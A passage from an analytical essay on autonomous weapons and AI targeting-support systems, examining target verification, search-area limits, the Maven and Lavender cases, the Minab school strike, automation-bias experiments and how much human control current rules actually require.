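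A newer, smaller model relies on a less distinctive target profile. IAI's *MINI HARPY* (2025) describes a weapon with a radar seeker, a camera and an infrared sensor, and claims it can automatically search for and attack "stationary and moving targets of all types". If a vehicle sends out no signal, the weapon has to recognise it by its appearance, and many vehicles look alike. IAI offers the Mini Harpy both as fully autonomous and with a person in the loop, so the buyer can choose how much control people keep.

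### What is known about Ukraine and other wars

The evidence from Ukraine is much better for terminal guidance, in which software completes an attack on a target that a person chose, than for autonomous search. Jamming explains much of the demand for terminal guidance. A pilot who steers by video often loses the picture in the last seconds, when the drone is low and close to the enemy's jammers, but software that keeps tracking the marked target can still complete the attack.

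Kakissis (2026) reported in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* that both Russia and Ukraine use AI-powered drones. An operator at a Ukrainian test site was flying one from The Fourth Law, a company that makes terminal guidance modules. A September 2026 report by the Ukrainian news agency УНН, *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* ("Without GPS or a constant link"), describes AI that helps drones navigate, recognise targets and correct their course under jamming, but cannot yet fully replace the operator.

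Some of this software also helps to find targets. Мартищенко, in *«Знайшов – уразив»* ("Found it, hit it"), quotes an enthusiastic account of software that spots a target a kilometre away and puts a box around it, when the pilot might not see it. If the pilot then has to confirm the target, this is a weak form of human approval, because a pilot who can't make out the object is mostly approving the software's identification of it.

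One example of an attack on named groups of targets came in June 2025, when Ukrainian drones hidden in lorries struck bombers parked at Russian air bases. Ukraine's security service said that some drones lost their signal and used AI to continue along planned routes. People had chosen those aircraft in advance, and few other objects look like parked bombers.

The most specific claim about autonomous search concerns a Russian drone, the V2U. Ukraine's military intelligence service said in 2025 that the V2U can search for and choose targets by itself, using a commercial Nvidia computing module. Ukraine is at war with Russia, but it also has access to wreckage. Captured parts can show what a drone is able to do, but they rarely show whether it chose its own target in a given strike. Outside observers can't tell either, because the drone looks the same whether it searched alone or a pilot aimed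 it.

Journalists tend to write more about where autonomous search is heading than about what has already happened. McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, and Fuchs (2026), in *KI am Schlachtfeld*, both describe growing autonomy, and Kakissis reports President Zelenskyy's warning that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027. These reports make it plausible that autonomous search will soon be widespread, but they don't establish how common it is now.

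The same problem affects the most cited case outside Ukraine. A UN panel reported that in Libya in March 2020, forces used Turkish-made Kargu-2 munitions with a true "fire, forget and find" capability against retreating fighters. Sari points out that even if the panel was right, its account does not show that the munitions carried out the whole process of developing and validating a target. They could have searched for a simple profile that people had loaded, which would still make them autonomous weapons.

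### When the weapon selects, and when its user does

Sari starts from the ordinary meaning of "select", which is to choose from among alternatives. NATO staff select targets by narrowing a large pool in many steps, as they did with the bridge. A user who sends a weapon to find "hostile radars in this valley" has done most of the narrowing. The weapon finishes it by finding candidates, checking them against the profile, perhaps ranking them, and committing to one.

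On this view, both people and an autonomous weapon can play a part in selection, but the weapon selects a target only if it chooses the specific object. A missile that homes in on a radar its crew has already picked does not select a target, however sophisticated its seeker. Nor does a mine, because it only reacts to whatever sets it off. Harpy does, because it chooses the specific object itself. The UN's draft text of June 2026 makes a similar distinction by excluding weapons whose users determined the specific target or group.

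The distinction matters because of the duty to verify targets, which Sari argues applies to the particular object that force will hit. Knowing that mobile rocket launchers are military objectives does not establish that an object detected by a sensor is a launcher and not a lorry. The appeals chamber reasoned similarly in the case of Dragomir Milošević, who commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo. It refused to judge attacks by the general character of the zones they hit and looked at who was targeted in each incident.

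Sari divides verification into four parts and asks who performs each one. The second weapon in the table is partly hypothetical. Sari models it on the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb with image recognition. An operator normally assigns each SPICE-250 a target, but Sari imagines the bomb searching for air defence vehicles and artillery at unknown positions.

| Part of verification | Harpy, searching for radars | Image-recognition weapon, searching for vehicles |
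|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | The weapon picks up signals in its area, adding to what staff already know | The weapon scans its area with a camera, adding to what staff already know |
| Assessing reliability | The weapon compares the signal with its library, to a level of certainty people have set | The weapon compares the image with learned features, to a level of certainty people have set |
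| Legal characterisation | People decide before launch that hostile radars are lawful targets | People decide before launch, unless the software later adjusts its own profile |
| Picking out the individual object | The weapon uses the signal that defines the class | The weapon uses visual features that only stand in for the class, and must keep track of the object until impact |

Sari concludes that the user can't complete the duty at launch, because nobody knows then which object the weapon will pick. Sari therefore disagrees with the ICRC, which holds that only people may judge whether an attack is lawful. Because an autonomous weapon acts without people after activation, the ICRC wants users to assess every strike it might make in advance, which is why it calls for tight limits on targets, area and time. Sari replies that there is nothing yet to assess. Those who say machines may never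 make any legal assessment must accept either that every autonomous weapon is unlawful, which the ICRC does not believe, or that the rule has exceptions.

Sari has found a real gap in the ICRC's position, but verifying everything in the target area in advance can narrow it. Suppose staff have watched a fenced firing range for two days, nobody else can get in, and the only vehicles there are enemy guns. They don't know which gun the weapon will strike, but they have verified every object it could strike. The Milošević ruling does not obviously rule this out, because the zones in that case also held civilians. The argument works only where people can foresee everything the weapon will encounter, which is the ICRC's reason for wanting the limits. In an area with both military targets and civilians, the weapon has to do part of the verification, so its users need good evidence, from tests in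 similar conditions, that it can.

Proportionality is harder still, because nobody can weigh the harm to bystanders against the value of a target without knowing where the target is and what is next to it. Sari sees three ways to deal with this. The weapon can send its sensor data to a person who makes the judgement, which takes time. It can make the judgement itself, which Sari thinks current AI can't do. Or its users can program it to break off the attack whenever it detects anything civilian nearby. The last is the most realistic for a weapon without a data link, but such a weapon would often return or crash without attacking anything. It would also need to detect the civilians, and most sensors can't detect people inside a house.

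### How limits in advance reduce mistakes

A calculation with invented numbers shows why the size of the search area matters so much. Suppose a weapon is searching for self-propelled guns in an area with 0.5 similar-looking civilian objects, such as diggers and large lorries, per square kilometre. Suppose also that its software has a 1 per cent chance of mistaking each one for a gun.

A box of 10 by 10 kilometres contains about 50 lookalikes. The chance that the software classifies all 50 correctly is 0.99 to the power of 50, or about 60 per cent, so the chance of at least one false match is about 40 per cent. A box of 2 by 2 kilometres contains about two lookalikes, and the chance of a false match falls to about 2 per cent.

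The time limit also matters because objects move. If a road through the small box carries 60 large lorries an hour, the weapon will encounter far more than the two lookalikes that were there at the start.

| Search | Lookalikes seen | Chance of at least one false match |
|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 km, nothing moving | 50 | 40% |
| 2 × 2 km, nothing moving | 2 | 2% |
| 2 × 2 km with a busy road, 10 minutes | 12 | 11% |
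| 2 × 2 km with a busy road, 2 hours | 122 | 71% |

A small box with a busy road can therefore be worse than a large empty one, if the weapon stays long enough.

These figures assume that the errors are independent, so that a mistake about one lorry doesn't make a mistake about the next more likely. This is often false. If the software confuses one model of digger with a gun, it will probably confuse every digger of that model, and low sun or snow can affect every object in the box at once. In the extreme case, where the software gets all 50 objects right or all 50 wrong, the chance of any false match is only 1 per cent, but when it happens, all 50 objects match. The average is still half a false match per search. Users who send many munitions with the same software should worry about the extreme case, because the munitions could destroy a whole fleet of civilian vehicles in one morning.

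The share of false matches also depends on whether a real target is in the box. Suppose there is one gun, which the weapon has an 80 per cent chance of recognising. In the large box, the weapon makes on average 0.8 correct matches and 0.5 false ones, so about 38 per cent of its matches are false. In the small box, about 2 per cent are false. If the gun has driven away, every match is false. Intelligence that a target is present is therefore one of the most useful controls, but it becomes less useful with every minute of delay, as it does in a planned strike.

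Users can also require a closer match before the weapon attacks. This lowers the 1 per cent, but the weapon will overlook more real guns, especially ones under camouflage nets. Shrinking the box does not have this drawback if the target is inside it.

### A convoy in the mountains, then in a town

*Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026), published by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, contains fictional cases for testing such limits. It leaves the legal conclusions to readers, so the answers below are only one way to approach the problem.

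In one scenario, two states, Alpha and Beta, are at war. Before dawn, Alpha's sensors detect a small Beta convoy carrying munitions and heavy equipment along a mountain road. It is heading for a narrow pass where steep slopes will soon hide it from above. The area has scattered houses, some people on foot, and light commercial vehicles that carry goods between villages. Each scenario has variables that users can set to be easier or harder. In the easiest version here, several sensors detect the same number and type of vehicles, the convoy's encrypted radio traffic is typical of an army, and almost no civilians are nearby.

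In that version, Alpha has little reason to let a weapon search for targets as long as it can see the convoy. An operator can mark particular lorries and the munitions can complete the approach. This is the first or second of the three uses.

The problem becomes harder once the convoy enters the pass and jamming cuts the data link, because a munition would then have to find the lorries again by itself. Alpha can work out that, at 30 kilometres an hour, they cover at most 5 kilometres in ten minutes. Because there is only one road, the search area is a strip 5 kilometres long. In open desert it would be a circle with a radius of 5 kilometres, or about 79 square kilometres, and after half an hour it would be nine times as large.

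The strip might contain two civilian lorries, which on the earlier figures gives about a 2 per cent chance of a false match. Alpha could lower this further by requiring several matching vehicles close together, ending the search after ten minutes, excluding stretches near houses, and allowing no more attacks than there are lorries in the convoy. With these limits and an almost empty road, a search after launch seems defensible. It seems much less defensible in the harder versions, where fog blurs the sensors' view and villagers are using the road.

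Now suppose the convoy reaches a town at eight in the morning. In a related scenario by Persi Paoli and colleagues, a Beta convoy mixes with civilian traffic, and its most valuable cargo travels in a commercial vehicle that Alpha can't pick out. A target profile broad enough to include that vehicle would also include every delivery lorry in the town.

| Control | Mountain road before dawn | Town in the morning |
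|---|---|---|
| Target profile | Military lorries and escorts, close together | Armoured escorts only |
| Search area | The strip of road the convoy could have reached, without the stretches near houses | None: a person picks the vehicle |
| Time limit | About ten minutes from the last sighting | As long as somebody keeps that vehicle in view |
| Human decision | Before launch | For each vehicle, just before impact |
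| If the data link fails | The weapon may continue within its limits | The weapon breaks off and comes down somewhere safe |
| Harm to bystanders | Assessed for the whole strip before launch | Assessed again for each strike |

The most important change is from limits set in advance to human approval. Shrinking the search box isn't enough, because a single street can contain more lookalikes than a whole mountainside. Even with better recognition software, a munition could correctly identify an ammunition lorry and attack it outside a school, where the exploding cargo would do more damage than the warhead. Alpha may have to wait until the convoy leaves the town, or give up the attack.

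Even a target as distinctive as Harpy's becomes difficult in a town. In another scenario, Beta hides a mobile air defence system among blocks of flats. The system transmits only briefly, imitates civilian communications and keeps moving, while rooftop antennas crowd the same frequencies. A radar-hunting weapon could mistake an antenna for the radar, or hit the right radar and bring down part of a block of flats. A commander could reasonably let the weapon search for an hour over a bare plateau, but in this city somebody should confirm the source of the signal by other means and check what surrounds it before the weapon dives.

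### Does urgency count if the attacker chose the moment?

The frigate's crew has little time because it is responding to a missile attack, whereas Alpha's deadline comes from wanting to hit the convoy before the pass hides it. In the harder version of the time variable, Alpha can attack in time only by using an autonomous system, so the deadline looks like a reason to give up human control.

Alpha's deadline has some weight because munitions that get through may kill its soldiers next week, and the law allows attackers to consider military needs when they decide what checks are feasible. Sari thinks that, other things being equal, people must verify a target themselves if they can feasibly do it better than the machine. But if human checking would take so long that the military advantage disappears, the law does not forbid handing all four parts of verification to the weapon, provided, Sari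 adds, that the weapon can verify targets well enough and the benefit outweighs the likely harm to civilians.

The second condition is easier to meet for a frigate than for Alpha. If the frigate waits, people on board may die within the minute, whereas if Alpha waits, it loses an opportunity and may get another further along the road. Alpha also made many of the choices that left it short of time, such as when to launch, whether to send a second drone to keep watch, and whether to buy munitions with a data link that resists jamming. If the duty to check targets did not cover those choices, an army could escape it by buying weapons that leave no time for checking.

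Jamming complicates this because the enemy causes the loss of contact. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* presents Ukraine's problem as balancing survival, autonomy and ethics. A country under invasion has a strong claim to weapons that work when the link fails. But Ukrainian and Russian crews both expect jamming, so they can decide before launch what a drone should do when it loses contact. Finishing an attack on a tank that the pilot has already marked needs very little new judgement. Jamming is a much weaker excuse for starting a search for other vehicles in the next village, because that needs a great deal of new judgement.

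Sometimes the enemy does determine when Alpha must act. If a radar is guiding missiles towards Alpha's aircraft, the crews may have only seconds, and a munition already circling nearby could save them. Their situation is then similar to the frigate's. This is a good reason to let the munition attack that radar at once, but not to let it search for others for the next two hours.

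## AI decision support: time pressure in planned strikes

Unlike a munition that searches for its own target, a decision-support system keeps a human decision at the moment of attack. An officer still approves each target, but software has found it, described it and perhaps ranked it above others. Alpha's staff had one convoy to consider, whereas a staff using this software may have a thousand targets to approve by evening. They can then be as short of time as a frigate's crew facing an incoming missile, even though they are not under attack themselves.

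### What the software does

The Maven Smart System, which Palantir makes for the US military, is a well-documented example of AI decision support. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how it combines radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into one picture. Commanders can ask for a list of radar stations or missile batteries ranked by strategic importance. The system also suggests which unit should attack, with what munitions and from what direction. After a strike, it can review the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. More than 100,000 people use it, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026).

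In Boyd's terms, this automates most of the "observe" step. It also automates much of "orient", because the software labels each object and estimates how much it matters. The software also drafts the decision for a person to approve. Staff are still supposed to ask whether the label is out of date, who else uses the building, and whether destroying it would help the campaign.

US policy requires people to select all targets (Defense One, 2026). Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, said in March 2026 that humans would always make the final decisions and that AI can turn work that took hours or even days into seconds (DefenseScoop). Both claims can be true, but if software can nominate a target in seconds and a proper check still takes half an hour, nominations accumulate faster than people can check them. The commander then has to find more reviewers, accept fewer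 targets or shorten the check.

The check matters because the software makes mistakes. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data from 2024 in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In conditions such as bad weather, Maven was correct less than 30 per cent of the time. Palantir has since changed the system, so these figures are a poor guide to its current performance. They also measure only object identification. Software that identifies a building correctly can still pass on false information about what the building is used for.

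### Gaza: what is known about the pace

Most of the public evidence about Israel's AI decision support systems comes from +972 Magazine and Local Call, two Israeli outlets that interviewed anonymous intelligence officers. The outlets reported that the military used three systems in Gaza after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. Habsora ("the Gospel") recommended buildings to bomb, Lavender marked people as suspected militants, and Where's Daddy alerted officers when a marked person entered his home.

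*Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) cites three figures from this reporting. Automation raised the output of targets from 50 a year to 100 a day. One officer normally spent about 20 seconds on each person Lavender had marked, mostly to check that the target was male. In roughly 10 per cent of cases, Lavender wrongly marked people who had only a loose connection to a militant group or none.

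The figure of 100 targets a day is the most reliable of the three, because Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of Israel's general staff, gave it publicly when describing the 2021 war in Gaza. The 20-second figure comes from one anonymous officer describing his own work, and the 10 per cent figure reportedly came from the army's own check of a few hundred names. Kochavi and the officer were describing different systems and different wars, so their figures together don't show that officers spent 20 seconds on each of 100 targets a day.

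The Israeli military disputed the reporting in a statement to the Guardian in April 2024. It said it did not use AI to identify militants, that Lavender was simply a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. The statement mainly describes what the rules required rather than what the officers said they did under pressure. Records of how long each review took and how many nominations were rejected would settle much of the dispute.

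The officers' account of incentives matters as much as the 20 seconds. One officer compared the work to a factory and said superiors judged staff by how many targets they produced. If so, rejecting a doubtful target would have counted against the reviewer.

### Iran: a thousand targets in a day

US forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the attack on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). In *AI at war in Iran* (2026), Harding counts 5,500 strikes in the first 11 days, an average of 500 a day. Klare reports a White House count of more than 13,000 targets after 38 days, or about 340 a day.

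These figures count targets struck and do not show how long anyone spent reviewing each one. The first thousand are especially hard to interpret because the United States chose the date of the attack, so staff could have examined those targets for months beforehand. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, who said operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review intelligence, but this is an informed outsider's judgement rather than a measurement.

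American officials describe a careful division of work between AI and people. In Jewish World Review's *war games*, a Central Command spokesman says that AI does the initial screening so that analysts can concentrate on higher-level analysis and verification. The Morung Express' *US highlights AI use in Iran operations* reports that Cooper told a Pentagon briefing in April, "Humans are always in the loop".

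The strike on the school in Minab, which apparently resulted from outdated intelligence, shows how little that assurance can mean. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation that drew on people involved in the internal review. Maven recommended the wrongly labelled site for attack on the first day. The sources said some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Specialists in preventing civilian harm never assessed the site, and Bloomberg linked this partly to staff cuts. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

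Accounts of the software's role conflict. According to Klare, officials told the New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake and blamed human error. Küsters and Conradie (2026), in *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”*, think it "increasingly certain" that Claude, Anthropic's language model, which was built into Maven, identified the school as a target. Their evidence is thin, consisting of a Substack post and a Guardian article whose headline suggests that AI was wrongly blamed. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets, though it works with Maven to identify points of interest.

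It may not be possible to attribute the mistake to humans or software alone. According to the most detailed accounts, people failed to update a database, software carried the old label over to a list of recommended targets, and other people accepted it. If the report in The New Arab is right, they also ignored the software's alerts.

The changes since then suggest that Central Command sees the problem similarly. Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building is civilian. Staff also use more public information and follow stricter procedures for refreshing targets before a strike. But Maven still can't correct the military's official databases, so errors in them can reappear.

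### How long each target gets

Suppose ten reviewers work a 12-hour shift and software gives them 1,000 targets to review. They have 10 × 12 × 60 = 7,200 minutes in total, or 7.2 minutes for each target.

Reviewers would have less time in practice. If two people must review every target, each has 3.6 minutes per target. If one person reviews each target but 50 of the targets need an hour each, the difficult ones use 3,000 minutes and leave about 4.4 minutes for each of the other 950. Neither figure includes time for meals or for questions to other offices.

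Seven minutes may be enough to compare coordinates, read a summary and look at one recent image, but it is not enough to find out who has moved into the flats next door. At 20 seconds per nomination, one of the ten reviewers could clear all 1,000 alone in about five and a half hours.

The value of the check depends on how many errors the reviewers catch. If 10 per cent of the nominations are wrong, the list contains 100 errors. The table assumes that reviewers never reject a correct target.

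| Share of errors that reviewers catch | Targets approved | Wrong targets approved | Share of approved targets that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| Half | 950 | 50 | 5.3% |
| 90 per cent | 910 | 10 | 1.1% |

All three rows satisfy a rule that a human must approve every target, but the number of wrong targets differs by a factor of ten.

The commander can reduce this time pressure. To give each nomination 30 minutes, the staff would need about 42 reviewers instead of ten, or the same ten working a little over four shifts. Software that finds targets faster could also give people more time to check each one, if the commander held the number of targets steady and moved the analysts it freed into verification. Central Command's spokesman describes something like this, but the officers in Gaza said the time saved went into producing more targets.

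### Chosen and imposed time pressure

Amoroso and colleagues distinguish *inherent* scarcity of time from *induced* scarcity. Their example of inherent scarcity is a warning of nuclear attack. Missiles typically arrive in less than 30 minutes, and no order from a superior can lengthen that time. In Gaza, they argue, commanders induced the scarcity by pressing staff to keep up with the software. Time is also inherently scarce when a missile is closing on a frigate, but the scarcity is induced when staff are rushed through a long list of buildings to strike.

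They doubt that AI saves much time even when time is inherently short. Suppose software recognises a nuclear launch four minutes sooner than people would. If leaders then need six minutes to make sure that it isn't a false alarm, they have two minutes less than before. Software that is highly accurate on average still needs this check, since one rare error could start a war, and opaque software makes the check slower because nobody can easily see why it raised the alarm. The argument is weaker if people would have needed just as long to verify the old system's warning, because the four minutes are then a real gain.

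The distinction between chosen and imposed pressure is harder to apply to fleeting targets. The enemy sets the deadline, but the attacker may lose only an opportunity by waiting, as with Alpha's convoy.

| Target | Where the deadline comes from | What waiting could cost |
|---|---|---|
| Missile approaching a ship | The enemy | The ship and its crew |
| Launcher preparing to fire | The enemy | Lives where its missile lands |
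| Launcher driving away | The enemy's movements | An opportunity, which may return |
| Headquarters on the first day of a surprise attack | The attacker's plan, and then the enemy's escape | Surprise |
| Factory or barracks | The attacker's schedule | Usually little |

Surprise attacks offer the strongest case for accepting time pressure that the attacker has chosen. Once the first bombs fall, commanders scatter and crews move their launchers, so hitting many targets at once can be a large advantage and may spare the attacker's own aircrews. But the need for simultaneous strikes is a poor reason to hurry the checks, because the attacker also chooses the day. Staff can finish reviewing the target list before then and recheck the riskiest entries on the last morning.

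Time pressure is an even weaker excuse for most fixed targets. By the White House's count, the targets in Iran included 1,450 in the industrial base, and factories do not move. The Minab building was also fixed, and staff had years to recheck it. A person who goes home every night, like those Where's Daddy tracked, is a fleeting target only because the attacker has decided to strike at home that night. If there is too little time to find out who else is in the house, the attacker can wait for another place or another day.

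A staff can use this difference to divide its time. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 nominations are fleeting. Two of the ten reviewers can handle those as they arrive, while the other eight spend half an hour on each of the 950 fixed targets, which takes them about five shifts. Strikes on factories would come a few days later. That delay might matter in some wars, but someone would have to show that it does, rather than assume that every target is urgent.

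Competition between armies also blurs the distinction. If each side speeds up because it expects the other to, neither would say it chose the pace. Amoroso and colleagues see this race as a reason for international rules, since an army that slows down alone may be at a disadvantage. The race explains very little about the pace of strikes in Gaza, though, because Hamas had nothing comparable to Israel's targeting software.

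### The case for extending meaningful human control

The debate over human control has focused on weapons that select targets themselves. Amoroso and colleagues want to extend "meaningful human control" to decision-support systems, even though these are designed to leave the decision to a person.

They start from the three roles they gave human operators in their earlier work on autonomous weapons: catching the system's failures, being answerable for the attack, and making a moral choice about using force. The first role matters most here. A reviewer who has no time, no independent information and a reason to approve cannot catch failures, so the formal decision becomes what they call a "procedural façade of control".

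The paper then adapts the ICRC's conditions for autonomous weapons, replacing limits on what a weapon may attack with requirements for what a reviewer must be able to do. The reviewer must be able to assess whether the software's perceptions are true, form a considered judgement of its advice, estimate the real effects of acting on it, and reject it. The paper recommends that armed forces design systems that slow people down at high-stakes decisions, define responsibilities along the chain of command, and train staff in "reflective skepticism". It favours a treaty but would accept national military manuals.

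DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, complains that "human in the loop" sets no minimum quality for the human's involvement and encourages officials to add a person somewhere and consider the problem solved. DiNapoli sees a gap in the regulation of target development and wants the standard of meaningful human control to cover it as well as the attack. Küsters and Conradie blame the incentives and institutions around the software more than the technology itself.

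This view is persuasive because it treats control as the ability to change the outcome. A person who approves a target after 20 seconds has more formal authority than a captain who switches on a ship's Phalanx gun, but may have less influence over what the weapon hits. The captain at least knows what kinds of object the gun will fire at and can see that the sea is empty.

Amoroso and colleagues go too far when they infer from the 10 per cent error rate that Israel accepted the "virtual certainty" of hitting unlawful targets, and so broke the rules on distinction and proportionality. Some mistakes are almost inevitable in a large campaign at any realistic error rate. With 1,000 targets and a 1 per cent chance of error on each, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.99^1000, or more than 99.99 per cent. If near-certainty of some error made a campaign unlawful, no large air campaign could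 be lawful. Their argument about precautions is better. Commanders who knew that one name in ten was wrong, and could have given reviewers more than 20 seconds, apparently failed to take a feasible step to verify their targets.

The proposal also leaves open whether seven minutes is enough for a review, and no single minimum would suit both an isolated radar and a house in a crowded street. A rule could instead list the checks a reviewer must complete, such as looking at an image less than a day old, and allow as much time as those checks take.

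### Experiments on automation bias

Experiments give some idea of how readily people defer to software, though most of the participants were not soldiers.

Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, received a suggestion from either a human analyst or an AI, and could then change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to over-rely on it, and this tendency levelled off among the most knowledgeable. If this holds for soldiers, a short introductory course on AI might increase their over-reliance on it.

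*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with 558 people in total. Participants briefly saw ambiguous images, judged whether each showed an enemy or a civilian, and decided whether to fire a simulated missile. The images were hard to read, so participants had good reason to want help, but the robot that then advised them agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, they reversed their decision in most cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to around 50.

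Two medical studies tested people with real expertise. Rosbach and colleagues (2025) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in images, with and without AI advice and time pressure. The advice improved their performance overall, but wrong advice overturned initially correct estimates at a rate of 7 per cent. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, though the sample was too small to rule out a moderate effect. It did seem to make the resulting errors larger. Qazi and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 44 physicians, all trained in using AI, to receive language-model advice that was either sound in every case or wrong in half of them. The group that received wrong advice scored 73 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85 per cent for the other group. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

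Not every study finds that people defer more to machines than to human experts. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands, with samples of 605, 904 and 1,345, the last made up of civil servants. When other evidence contradicted the advice, participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm than a human expert. In the second experiment, participants followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype, but the civil servants did not do this. Amoroso and colleagues cite this "selective adherence" as a danger. For example, a reviewer who already suspects every man in a district might more readily accept advice that identifies one of them as a target.

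Together, the experiments make it likely that some reviewers will accept bad advice they could have caught, and that training alone won't prevent it. They are weaker evidence that time pressure is the main cause. Time pressure might matter mostly because it stops people from looking for other evidence, an effect these tasks do not measure. The participants had the image or the patient's notes in front of them, whereas a target file like Minab's may contain no trace of the error.

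The military setting adds pressures that a laboratory lacks. Hawley found that Patriot crews learned to trust a system that was nearly always right. Amoroso and colleagues add that an officer who wrongly overrides the software has to answer for it personally, while one who follows it can blame the software.

### The dispute over faster loops

The case for speed comes from John Boyd, who argued that the side that moves faster through a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting gains an advantage. In a commentary for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, Raska argues that AI already helps Ukraine in this way. Software can process drone footage in seconds that people might need hours to go through, and Ukrainian forces can often strike before the Russians respond. In some situations, such as defence against hypersonic missiles, Raska expects machines to run the whole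 loop within limits that people set beforehand.

Speed can also protect civilians. If a launcher is about to fire at a town, staff who find it and approve a strike on it in ten minutes may save people whom slower staff would not save. Software might also notice a school that a tired analyst would miss.

The benefit of speed has a limit that depends on the target. Suppose a launcher stays in one place for 20 minutes and an aircraft needs eight minutes to reach it. Staff who take 30 minutes to find and approve the target will always miss it, and staff who take 12 will just succeed. Cutting the 12 minutes to 12 seconds adds a margin for delay but not much else. A factory doesn't move, so speed brings hardly any benefit. People who make general claims about faster decision loops often treat every second saved as an advantage.

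Johnson objects that the "orient" step is hard to automate. Automation is useful when information is good and the judgement is fairly predictable, but in war often neither is true, because an enemy reacts and deceives. Johnson borrows the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea that accidents are hardest to stop in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, meaning that each step quickly triggers the next. A targeting process that goes from a database to a strike in minutes leaves very little time to correct a mistake, whereas a loosely coupled system such as a university usually leaves enough. Johnson also doubts that armies can confine the effects of automation to small tactical decisions, since one bad strike can change the course of a war.

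Raska partly agrees, and notes that Boyd wanted to disrupt the opponent's orientation as well as move faster. So the two disagree more about how much of war consists of tasks AI does well than about what it does badly. AI is good at recognising a launcher in drone footage, for example, but not at deciding whether destroying the launcher will help to end the war.

The war with Iran offers some evidence about that second kind of decision. By July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets was mostly exhausted, yet in November Iran was still attacking US forces in the region, according to O'Connor. Feldstein thinks leaders have confused speed and scale with victory. A very fast targeting process did not produce a quick victory, but a slower one might not have done better, and the fault may lie with the war's aims.

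The claim that AI makes strikes more precise also lacks good support. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) examined the early use of Maven in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced civilian harm, which increased. Other things can change during a campaign, so the increase does not prove that the software caused it. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often comes from assumptions nobody challenges, and that AI that only copies existing work can speed up that kind of error. Lewis said militaries rarely ask for features that would prevent it.

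White (2026), writing for the US Army War College, fears that the observe-orient-decide-act loop is turning into a straight line, without the feedback that lets a loop correct itself. In the first stage, software merges "observe" and "orient" into instant recognition. In the second, it predicts what the enemy might do. In the third, which White calls "predict-act", the system acts as soon as its confidence passes a threshold, with no human decision in between. An enemy could trick the software into a predictable response, or two automated systems could trigger each other's responses, much as trading algorithms did in the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010.

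White's examples are too varied to support one conclusion. Phalanx and Aegis predict where a missile will be in a few seconds, which is mostly physics, and Phalanx corrects its aim as it fires. Predictions about people are much more dangerous. What an enemy commander will do next week depends on intentions, which the commander may change on learning that somebody is predicting them. Maven is not a predict-act system in White's sense, because a person approves each strike, but it comes close to being one when the reviewer nearly always agrees within seconds.

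Most of White's remedies take effect before the fighting. White recommends that commanders demand near-certainty in an ambiguous crisis but accept less certainty when under attack, make restraint the default response to uncertainty, and have teams try to fool their own software. Commanders would also require staff to reconstruct by hand the reasoning behind randomly chosen machine-made plans.

A similar method could test whether the people who approve targets catch errors. Airport security managers insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans to see whether screeners notice. A targeting staff could add invented target nominations with known faults to the list, and remove them before anyone acts on them. If reviewers missed all 20 faults in such a test, their commander could be about 95 per cent confident that they catch fewer than 14 per cent of errors of that kind, because a team with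 a higher catch rate would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of missing every one. The commander would then know to slow the flow of nominations or add reviewers, even if the policy already required human approval.

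## Rules that set the level of control by type of use

Requiring a person to approve every attack did not protect the school in Minab, and on a frigate it could get the crew killed. Some governments and scholars have therefore drafted rules that require different amounts of control for different uses. The oldest is the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, which Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defence, issued in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

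### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the most recent version whose text is public, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate". In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, the US government explained that the word is meant to be flexible, because the right level can differ between weapons, types of warfare and the functions of a single weapon. The phrase therefore doesn't always require human approval, or even a human veto.

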